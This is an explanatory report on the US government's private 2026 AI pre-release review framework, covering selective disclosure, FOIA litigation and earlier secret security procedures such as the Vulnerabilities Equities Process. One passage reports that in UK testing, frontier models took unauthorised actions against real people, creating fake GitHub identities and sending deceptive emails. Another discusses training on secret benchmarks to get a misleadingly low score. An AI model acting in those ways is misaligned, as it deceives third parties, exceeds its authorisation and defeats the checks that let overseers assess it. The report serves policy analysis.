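# Private government briefings to AI developers on security expectations: cases, reasons and accountability

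## What a government can keep private when it reviews AI models

On 4 August 2026 White House staff met representatives of leading AI companies to go over a document that sets out how the US government will review powerful AI models before release. The companies included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to unnamed sources cited in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three more unnamed sources, who said the White House did not plan to publish the document. At the end of October the government was still withholding the text and faced a lawsuit seeking its release.

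In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June ("the order"), President Trump had told officials to produce the document ("the framework"). Showing it to invited companies was selective disclosure, which means giving information to chosen parties while withholding it from everyone else with an interest in it. Governments do this often and mostly without controversy, as when police warn only the bank that a fraud is aimed at. The August briefing is harder to judge because the framework sets a procedure for a whole industry.

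### Frontier models and the bodies that test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. CBS News, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, traced the worry about such models to their skill at finding long-overlooked vulnerabilities in crucial software. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended, such as reading a hospital's patient files. The same model can help an owner find and repair the mistake or help an intruder find and use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give selected partners its Mythos model before wider release so that they could strengthen their defences. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), likened the order's treatment of frontier models to the treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics,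 which have civilian and military uses.

Models can also cause trouble without an intruder. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber-security tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safety filters, so the count is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

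Pre-release review is government testing of a model before its developer releases it. In the United States, taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask officials whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", the label for models that fall under the review. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and agencies can test how the model could help an attacker or a defender. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies that take part may face searching questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave).

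Several American bodies share the work. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the White House office for cyber-security policy, and *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经), named it as host of the August meeting. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, and its director decides which models count as covered. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has only a consulting role under the order, although NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The choice of lead agency affects secrecy because a standards institute routinely publishes much of its work, while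 an intelligence agency does not.

The developers hold the models and much of the expertise. A columnist argued in Semafor's *View* that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government, and that the review's practical use is to give officials a head start on what is coming.

### The rule, the test, the results and the participants

A government can make a separate decision about publishing each of four parts of a review:

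- The rule: who must do what and when, and the threshold of capability at which a model falls under the review.
- The test: the tasks that examiners set the model, and how they score its answers.
- The company's data and results: the model itself, the documents that the developer hands over, and how the model performed.
- The participants: the developers that submit models, and the trusted partners, meaning organisations cleared to use a covered model before its general release.

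A school exam has much the same parts as a government review of an AI model. The exam board publishes the syllabus so that schools know what to teach. It keeps the questions secret until the day, because a pupil who had seen them could memorise the answers, and her mark would no longer measure what she knows. The marks go only to the pupil and her school. It is generally no secret which schools enter candidates. Nobody thinks the need to guard the questions justifies hiding the syllabus, and a board that showed the syllabus only to a few favoured schools would be expected to explain why.

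Much of this applies to AI tests too. A developer that knew the tasks in a cyber test could train its model on them and get a score that meant very little. Unlike most pupils, it might even want a low score, because a high one brings the model under review. The comparison is weaker once the test is over. An exam board can publish last year's questions, but a cyber test may contain working attacks on software that people still use, and those stay dangerous long after the test.

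The day after the briefing, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said in *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." His distinction is sound, but it leaves open whether the benchmark itself needs to be secret. That depends on what a developer can do with advance knowledge of it. Semafor's columnist pointed out that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests of car safety. However, a carmaker that designs for a published crash test has to build a stronger car, while a developer that trains a model on published questions may improve only the model's score.

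The threshold is part of the rule, because a developer needs to know it to tell whether the rule applies. But if officials express it as a score on a secret test, they cannot explain it fully without describing the test. The law firm Mintz (2026) noted that frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois define the models they cover by computing power, while the order uses classified benchmarks. A developer can add up its own computing power to tell whether its model is covered, but with a classified benchmark it has to ask the government. However, computing power is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack.

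A government can also publish results, as UK AISI did in July with figures for two named models. The list of participants matters because trusted partners get early use of a tool that finds flaws in software, including their own and their competitors'. Nolan reported that neither the public nor most of the industry knew in August who these partners were, and Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify.

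### Classified, withheld and confidential information

Information is classified when an authorised official marks it for protection because its release could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, and passing it on can be a crime. A company that receives classified findings about its own model is not free to publish them.

Officials can also withhold unclassified information by not publishing it, and they have much more freedom over whom to show it to than they do with classified information. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official defended this practice to Axios, saying that the administration did not have to "broadcast" information to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

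Members of the public can challenge this secrecy through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. *Freedom of Information Act*, an archived guide for requesters from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), lists national security, internal deliberation, lawyers' advice and confidential business information among the grounds for refusal. Access also depends on which office holds the record. ONCD answers requests for its own records but not for those of the White House Office, a separate part of the president's staff, according to its *FOIA and Legal* page.

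Confidential company information, such as customer lists or the inner workings of an unreleased model, belongs to a business that shares it on the understanding that officials will protect it. The protection exists for the company's benefit, and the company can usually waive it. Google did something similar on 21 July 2026 when it disclosed, as Forlini reported, that officials had access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before the launch. If the government had classified the arrangement, Google could not have announced it on its own authority.

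Several of these protections can apply to one document. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that in October the government cited national security, a statute on sharing cyber-security information and a privilege for internal advice to defend its refusal to release the framework. The national-security ground is in tension with the official's August remark, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Each ground needs separate scrutiny because it can justify withholding only the passages it applies to. Protecting a company's test scores, for example, is a reason to black out the scores but not a paragraph that tells developers how to apply.

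### Telling developers first, and never telling the public

Some selective disclosure is temporary. Officials who write rules for an industry often show a draft to the firms that will have to follow them, and Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August deadline. Security researchers who find a software flaw similarly tell the manufacturer first, allow time for a repair and then publish. Once the text is published, competitors can see whether the firms that were consulted got terms that suit them, and researchers can argue that the threshold is in the wrong place.

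Permanent secrecy removes that later check. A firm that was not invited to the briefing cannot tell whether its model is covered or what it would be agreeing to if it volunteered. People in the industry feared that uninvited firms would stay out of the review for this reason, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Even an invited firm cannot point the public to the relevant passage if it thinks officials have departed from the framework.

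It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a government is delaying publication or never intends to publish. People familiar with the August briefing told Semafor that officials had ruled out releasing the framework and, at the same meeting, had promised a public event to promote it later in the month. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. A publication date would have told outsiders that the secrecy was temporary.

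### How far to trust accounts of an unpublished document

Published texts are the best evidence of what a government has formally decided, and press reports sometimes differ from them. A CNN story, which the local station 10News ran as *White House to meet with top AI companies ahead of first*, said that *Executive Order 14409* (2026) states that the framework's details will stay private. The order's text in the Federal Register contains no such statement. Axios correctly reported that the order does not require publication, but the order does not forbid it either. Axios also reported that the threshold is classified, whereas the order applies that word to the benchmarking process and leaves the threshold's status unclear. Press accounts also tend to count the 30 days back from a model's public release, while the order counts them back from the model's release to "other trusted partners".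 The order is itself limited as evidence because its drafters could not describe a framework that officials had yet to finish.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit for the framework, is solid evidence of what the plaintiff wants but much weaker evidence that its allegations are true. The same caution applies to the group's web page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), which asserts that the review has no legal authority of any kind. That is the plaintiff's argument, and the government may contest it.

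A sworn declaration deserves more weight because a signer who lies risks prosecution for perjury, but only on matters the signer knows first-hand. Two of the declarations in the case are *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Hendrix, 2026), by the editor of the news site Tech Policy Press, and *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), by a lawyer at Protect Democracy. Both signers can speak with authority about their own organisations' work, but their jobs don't give them first-hand knowledge of what the framework contains.

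The government's court filings are most useful for basic facts, such as a record's date and length. An agency that defends a FOIA refusal in court commonly produces a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. On Bot Mutiny's reading, the government acknowledges in the October index that a seven-page framework dated 31 July exists. An index can also lead to public material. The Justice Department (2025) summarised a case in which an intelligence office's index linked to a senators' letter that the CIA had already released in redacted form. The grounds given for withholding are one party's position until a judge rules on them. Under the standard set out by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the court considers the refusal afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and requires the agency to justify withholding the records.

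Named sources can be held to their words, but few of those who commented in August had seen the framework. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". McGuire's remark is evidence of how an informed outsider saw the decision. Anthropic, Google and Meta, which were about to see the text, declined to comment to CNN.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from anonymous accounts. Some of their claims are easy to test. In a Bloomberg report reprinted as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*, people described the 4 August meeting in advance, asking for anonymity because the White House had not announced it. The meeting took place the next day. Outsiders can't check claims about the contents of an unpublished text in this way, and repetition by several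 outlets is weak confirmation. On 3 August, Axios and CNN quoted a White House official in nearly identical words, saying that the framework was complete and that talks with industry about next steps were under way. Both quotes probably came from a single prepared statement, so they are good evidence of the official position but should be counted as one source.

Anonymous accounts also conflict. Axios reported that three companies had commented on a draft before the deadline. But on the morning of the briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* quoted people familiar with the plans as saying that the same three companies, and Meta, had yet to see the details. The draft may have lacked detail, the text may have changed considerably after the companies read it, or one set of sources may have been wrong.

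## Earlier closed briefings: cyber-security partnerships and the first AI testing agreements, 2008 to 2025

American officials were giving technology companies private security briefings long before they began to review AI models. One long-running forum for this is the Enduring Security Framework, a working group in which US agencies discuss threats to computer systems with the companies that build those systems. Its name is easy to confuse with that of the 2026 document.

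### Classified briefings for chief executives

The Enduring Security Framework grew out of officials' worries about foreign investment in American companies and informal meetings between industry and the deputy secretary of defense, according to the group's booklet on its own history (Enduring Security Framework, 2024). In October 2008 the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, pledged in a letter to sponsor it. Its steering group, which includes chief executives and senior officials, first met in January 2009. Panels of specialists from government and industry do the technical work.

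In spring 2010, officials told a group of executives with one-day top-secret clearances, "We can turn your computer into a brick," according to an unnamed participant quoted in an NPR report, *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs* (Michigan Public, 2012). An attacker who got into a computer could leave it useless by changing its firmware, the low-level software that tells the hardware how to work. Manufacturers already knew about the weakness in the design but hadn't realised that someone could use it to destroy a computer. They changed the design after the briefing, and NPR reported no damage.

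Government emails broadly support this account. In June 2012 General Keith Alexander, the director of the NSA, described the group's work to Eric Schmidt of Google in *Invitation to Enduring Security Framework Mobility Meeting* (Schmidt and Alexander, 2012). He wrote that the government had worked with Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft to secure the BIOS, the firmware that starts a personal computer. He explained that people from a few companies would first agree on security principles. Officials would then call chief executives to a classified session, describe the threat and ask them to commit their companies to the changes. Alexander invited Schmidt to a four-hour session of this kind on mobile devices, in a secure building near San Jose airport. Schmidt declined because he expected to be on the east coast.

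In these sessions, as in the White House briefing of August 2026, officials chose the companies, met them in private and asked for voluntary co-operation. But the executives in 2010 learned about a danger, while those in 2026 saw a procedure that the government would follow, and secrecy about a danger is much easier to justify. According to NPR, some of the attack tools that officials described in the earlier briefings were American weapons, which the government rarely discusses. Mike McConnell, a former director of national intelligence, worried publicly that someone might steal such tools and sell them to terrorists. Until the manufacturers had repaired the firmware, attackers could also have learned from a public warning where to look.

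The manufacturers whom officials warned in 2010 could fix the problem themselves, so computer owners benefited without needing to hear the secret. Anne Neuberger, the group's first chief, claimed in the official booklet that the work had protected millions of machines. She was describing her own programme, but the manufacturers' decision to change their designs suggests that they took the warning seriously.

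But the group had few members, so a manufacturer outside it might have had the same flaw without knowing that it was urgent. McConnell asked how the government could share such information with American companies in general, quickly and without classifying it.

The public learned about the briefings in stages. Participants talked to NPR in 2012, mostly anonymously. The NSA released Alexander's emails in 2013 in response to a FOIA request. Earlier, when the privacy group EPIC sued for records of the agency's work with Google after a hack from China in January 2010, the NSA had refused to confirm or deny that it had any, according to an EPIC note reprinted by beSpacific. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, thought sharing security information was essential, but she objected in ZNetwork's *Emails Reveal Close Google Relationship With NSA* that it had been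 going on informally, with no known and transparent method for getting the information to the right people.

The group later began to publish under its own name. The official booklet dates its first publicly attributed product, a paper on threats to 5G mobile networks, to May 2021, but doesn't rule out that other agencies had already published some of the group's advice as their own. Guidance on software supply chains and open-source software followed in 2022 and 2023. By then the group had settled on a practice common among security agencies, sharing threat information privately with participating companies and publishing the advice for everyone.

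### A secret rule for software flaws

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is a closer precedent for the framework because it is a procedure. It governs what US agencies do when they find zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. An agency can tell the maker, who will probably fix the flaw, or keep it secret and use it to break into computers. If the agency keeps it secret, criminals and foreign governments may also find it and use it against Americans. Officials wrote a charter for the process in 2010, and the process remained classified until 2014.

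Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw. The agency that finds the flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding the flaw. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, a review board votes. If the decision is to disclose, the agency has seven business days to act. The board reviews each year any flaw it has decided to withhold. Some flaws never reach the board, including those that agencies buy under a non-disclosure agreement.

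In April 2014 security researchers revealed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software that many websites use, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had secretly exploited it for at least two years. ODNI denied this. To support its denial, it disclosed for the first time that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to tell software makers about such flaws, and said that the process favoured telling them.

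This reassurance left out the fact that most of the agencies covered by the government's written rule had not followed it for about three years. According to Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber-security adviser, only the NSA had been reviewing flaws between 2010 and 2013, and it had not been sending its decisions up to the National Security Council. Nobody outside government could have noticed, because nobody outside knew the rule existed.

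### The lawsuit for the process

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, requested records of the process on 6 May 2014 and sued ODNI and the NSA on 1 July. That December, ODNI (2014) sent EFF three redacted documents, citing the exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, internal deliberations and personal privacy. The government told EFF that the charter itself was classified in full, then released a redacted copy in 2015, a few weeks before a court was due to hear the dispute.

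The redactions in that copy covered every reference to "offensive" use of software flaws. Officials had argued that merely admitting to such use would damage national security. EFF responded with a brief that collected officials' public remarks about it, and the government dropped this argument. It released a much fuller version on 14 January 2016, according to the timeline in Mozilla's *VEP History* (2017). The request had taken a little over 20 months.

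The government then won the case. Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read the complete document in private and upheld all the remaining redactions (*Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2016). EFF had argued that officials could no longer withhold facts they had already discussed in public. The judge applied a strict test, under which an earlier official disclosure must match the withheld passage and be at least as specific. Discussing a policy in general terms therefore does not oblige the government to release its details. He also declined to criticise the government for its earlier redactions, because he found no sign of bad faith and thought courts should not punish an agency for reconsidering when a requester raises good arguments.

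The government had withheld a header that ran across the pages of the VEP charter, arguing that it recorded internal advice. EFF replied that advice loses its protection once officials adopt the policy. Judge Seeborg let the government withhold the header because it reflected the discussion that led to the policy, while the rest of the document set out the policy itself. He quoted *NLRB v. Sears*, in which the Supreme Court read the exemption for internal advice as requiring agencies to disclose opinions that embody their "effective law and policy". An agency can therefore use this exemption to protect the arguments that led to a rule much more easily than the rule itself. To keep an adopted rule secret, it generally needs another ground, such as classification, which the government used successfully for much of what remained hidden in the charter.

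EFF got most of the document before the judge ruled, because the government twice chose to release more text when its arguments were challenged. The judgment therefore does not show that the lawsuit failed. But the case is a poor guide to what a court would have ordered if officials had refused to release more.

### What the public charter changed

On 15 November 2017 the first Trump administration published a revised charter on the White House website. The Washington Times (2017) called it the first public explanation of how the government decides whether to keep software flaws secret, but EFF had obtained an earlier version almost two years before. The newspaper correctly reported that the government had lost control of classified hacking tools, and that attackers had used them against victims in America and abroad. Officials who wanted to continue keeping some flaws secret had to persuade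 the public that they did so carefully.

Rob Joyce, the White House cyber-security coordinator, argued in a statement reprinted by Sauter (2017) in *Document* that telling software makers about every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament", since America's adversaries would not do the same. He also thought it irresponsible to keep every flaw secret. His solution was to publish the unclassified parts of the charter for reviewing flaws and keep many of the individual flaws classified. The published parts showed which departments sat on the review board and what kinds of flaw it considered. He also promised an annual report with figures.

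Zero Day reports that the new charter also gave priority to the public's interest unless there was an overriding need to use the flaw, whereas the old text had emphasised the government's own interests. The new charter made the National Security Council responsible for overseeing the process. Publication gave people something specific to criticise, though it did not cause these changes by itself. After the 2016 release, civil-liberties groups had complained that the board had no member representing the public and no independent overseer.

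Figures took much longer to appear. Congress required ODNI by law to report on the process each year, with an unclassified appendix. Senator Ron Wyden published the first of these appendices to become public, around January 2025. ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that agencies disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public in fiscal year 2023, including ten that the board had withheld in an earlier year. It does not give the number that makers later fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that figure.

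Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through review. This is the most important claim about the process, but outsiders can't check it because the appendix omits the total number of flaws the board considered in the year. The appendix also leaves out the flaws that bypassed review. According to an aide to Wyden, the public still can't tell how often agencies that use flaws for hacking outvote agencies that defend against it.

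An outsider can now read the rule but can't tell whether officials apply it as they say, and what happened between 2010 and 2013 shows that this limit matters in practice. Still, the public text has been useful. *After the Flood* (Jason Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process has to change because AI will uncover so many new flaws. Daniel once worked with the process in the White House, and because the text is public, he can now debate its future with people who never had a clearance.

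### Published commitments and reporting duties for AI developers

In July 2023 the Biden White House publicly set out its first expectations of frontier AI developers by publishing voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The companies promised to have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, because anyone who stole the weights would have the model. The wording was general, but any rival or researcher could read it and ask whether a company had kept its promise.

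Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected their weights and the results of red-teaming. Until officials set a permanent threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule was public, but the reports went to the government and the companies' data stayed confidential, roughly the division that Joyce had defended for software flaws.

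### The testing agreements of August 2024

The first formal testing agreements were less open. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that later became CAISI, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they would allow formal collaboration on research, testing and evaluation. The memoranda gave NIST access to the two companies' new models, but Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding.

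The public therefore knew from the start which companies had agreed to testing and broadly why. It is unclear whether the institute ever released the memoranda themselves. Their text matters to anyone comparing the two deals, and to smaller developers thinking of asking for one, because an announcement can say that testers will have access to a model without saying how long they will have it, who will see the results, or what happens if the company disagrees with them.

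In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI, in partnership with UK AISI, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in their systems. The two companies published some of the results in accounts of the improvements they had made. Telling the developer before the public, as security researchers do with software flaws, protects users until the flaw is repaired. But a company that writes the public account of its own weaknesses has some choice over what to include, and the account is stronger evidence that testing led to repairs than that the repairs were sufficient.

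### A public memorandum with a classified annex

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The main text is public, but it has a classified annex, which is described in the public text only as covering further sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. Outsiders therefore know that the annex exists and roughly what it covers, which is more than they knew about the VEP charter before 2014.

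The memorandum divided model testing along similar lines. The AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering dangers such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. It was to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. Other agencies would run classified tests that needed secret knowledge. The NSA had 120 days to develop the ability to test how much a model could help an attacker break into computers. The Department of Energy, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks. It needed classified facilities because an examiner must know a bomb's design to judge whether a model has revealed part of it.

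Developers would hear the results privately. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would be the main point of contact for telling the developer and recommending what to do. The institute also had to send the president a yearly summary of its findings, but the memorandum did not require anyone to publish it. The institute had 180 days to publish general guidance on how developers should measure dangerous capabilities and test their safeguards. The memorandum also directed the NSA and other security agencies to publish unclassified guidance on known weaknesses in AI systems "where appropriate", which gave them considerable discretion.

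This arrangement made a standards body the developers' main contact, although intelligence and weapons agencies did some of the testing. The 2026 order let the NSA's director decide which models to cover and gave NIST only a consultative role. Both presidents wanted classified tests, but the earlier memorandum shows that an administration could want them and still publish a fairly detailed account of each agency's tasks and deadlines.

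The memorandum proves that officials had planned a private route for security advice to developers, but it does not show what advice the intelligence agencies gave through that route in 2024 and 2025, or whether they gave any. The NSA's testing capability was due by 21 February 2025 and the AI Safety Institute's guidance by 22 April. Donald Trump returned to office before either deadline and revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, removing the legal basis for the reporting duties. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave the institute its present name, CAISI. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under the new name, as NIST's account from that September shows.

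### Who opened the secret procedures

Officials helped make the VEP public by promoting it themselves. They mentioned it in 2014 because they wanted credit for restraint, and EFF used that and later remarks to argue that it made no sense to praise the process publicly while keeping all of it secret. Judge Seeborg's ruling shows that this argument carries limited weight in court, but it was enough to get the government's lawyers to release most of the text.

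Disclosure took several institutions and about 15 years, from the first charter to the first published count. A private group obtained the old rule, and the White House chose to publish the new one. Congress had to pass a law to get figures, and a senator then had to make them public. Each step depended on the one before. EFF could not have requested the charter in 2014 if ODNI had not mentioned the process, and Congress would have struggled to demand figures on a procedure that few of its members knew about.

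This history gives some reason to doubt the government's predictions of harm. Officials said that admitting to the offensive use of software flaws would damage national security, then admitted it, and less than two years later a White House official defended the practice at length in a public statement. Nobody has shown that the admission did any damage, though nobody has carefully measured its effects, and the government never had to reveal the specific flaws it most wanted to protect.

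These are also only the cases that came to light. People cannot request records about a procedure that officials never mention and no participant describes to a reporter. The VEP stayed secret in this way for four years, whereas a published order announced the 2026 framework before officials had written it.

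## April to June 2026: private consultation and the executive order

The second Trump administration mostly left AI developers alone in its first year. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to the public. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to look for flaws in important software. Within a month of the announcement, the administration began planning a review of AI developers' models.

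### Mythos and the alarm over software flaws

Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described a few that had since been fixed. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

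Outside experts could check these examples but had to take the total largely on trust, because most of the flaws were still open to attack. In mid-April, Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) put the unrepaired share at 99%. For many of these flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document that doesn't reveal the contents but lets anyone check later that the document hasn't changed. This disclosure was also selective, but Anthropic promised to publish the details after each repair and to report on the whole project within 90 days.

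Anthropic told government officials about Mythos before letting any outsider use it, according to an unnamed company official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The official said the briefings covered both attack and defence, and included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed on the record that the company had briefed the administration, Cyber Daily reported. These briefings reversed the direction of the 2010 firmware briefings, in which officials warned manufacturers about a danger.

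Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and the White House told all federal agencies to phase out its tools. Officials still wanted to hear about Mythos. Anthropic briefed agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, according to unnamed sources in Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Its executives also briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May.

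Intelligence agencies had mixed interests in a model like this. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov/FCW that it had huge potential for the government's hackers. But she expected a debate about what to do with the flaws it found, since any that American hackers exploited in an adversary's network might also exist in American infrastructure. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists to settle this question, and its reviewers disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in about two months.

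The order of 2 June does not mention Mythos or Anthropic, so the case that the model prompted it rests on the timing, the order's emphasis on hacking and press accounts. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traced the plan to worries about systems like Mythos. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) suggested that the order might have given a cyber-security job to the Treasury because Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had reportedly played a large part in AI policy since Mythos appeared. Mythos is therefore the most likely trigger, though officials may have had other, undisclosed reasons.

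### New testing agreements

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI heard about the government's plans before the public did. White House officials described some of the options to the companies' executives in the last week of April, according to a New York Times report summarised in Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). One option was a government review of new models. The Times published its account on 4 May, citing officials and people who knew about the talks.

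The next day the government announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do related research. They also support testing in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they give CAISI feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

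Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. A public model will usually refuse to help someone break into a computer, so testing that version would mostly measure how well it refuses. Removing the safeguards shows what the model could do for an attacker who found a way round them. It also makes the test copy more dangerous than the public one, which is a good reason for strict rules on who can handle it.

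NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This suggests that pre-release review was already fairly routine before Trump signed the executive order. But NIST did not name the models, break the figure down by developer or report any results. The total also covers all of CAISI's evaluations up to that day, so it does not show how much testing the three new partners had agreed to.

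CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. MeriTalk identified these as the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not say which terms had changed. Outsiders therefore knew which five companies had agreed to testing and the broad purpose of the deals, which was about as much detail as they had in 2024.

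### The briefing of 19 May

On Tuesday 19 May, ONCD briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI on a planned executive order. The Information first reported the briefing, citing unnamed sources, two of whom said that cloud providers, chip makers, cyber-security firms and banks also attended. The sources described a voluntary arrangement in which developers would share their models with the government up to 90 days before public release. They expected Trump to sign the order as soon as that Thursday.

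Reuters repeated the story the next day in *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (Srivastava, 2026), adding only that Anthropic declined to comment and that OpenAI and Reflection AI had not immediately replied. The report therefore does not independently confirm the story. A leaked draft of the order provided better support, because it contained the voluntary arrangement and the 90 days that the sources had described.

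The White House also sent a draft to private-sector representatives late on Tuesday 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. The signing was planned for Thursday 21 May, so they had less than two days to object. Everyone else had to rely on press reports until an official text became available on 2 June.

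This was a milder form of selective disclosure than the August briefing. The audience was broader, and the companies' advantage would be temporary because a signed order would appear in the Federal Register. However, seeing a draft is most valuable while the text can still change, and publishing the signed order does not give others a chance to influence the draft.

### The cancelled signing

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He also said he had thought it "could have been a blocker", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

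Unnamed sources gave other explanations. Some of the four sources in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend. Politico's sources, as relayed by SiliconANGLE, named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, as opponents of the order, and OpenAI as a supporter. Sacks reportedly took his objections directly to the president. Accounts differ on whether he did so on the Wednesday night or the Thursday morning, but agree that he worried a voluntary review could become compulsory and slow American companies down.

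There were also practical objections to the 90-day wait. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted whether CAISI had the staff to review so many at once. According to PPC Land (2026), some critics feared that the wait would stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests.

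From the other side, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the milder draft. They argued that without it the government would still get access to models, but through private deals with no stable rules. They also warned that letting officials help choose which companies get early access would let the government pick winners, particularly when the choice depends on a classified test.

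### From 90 days to 30

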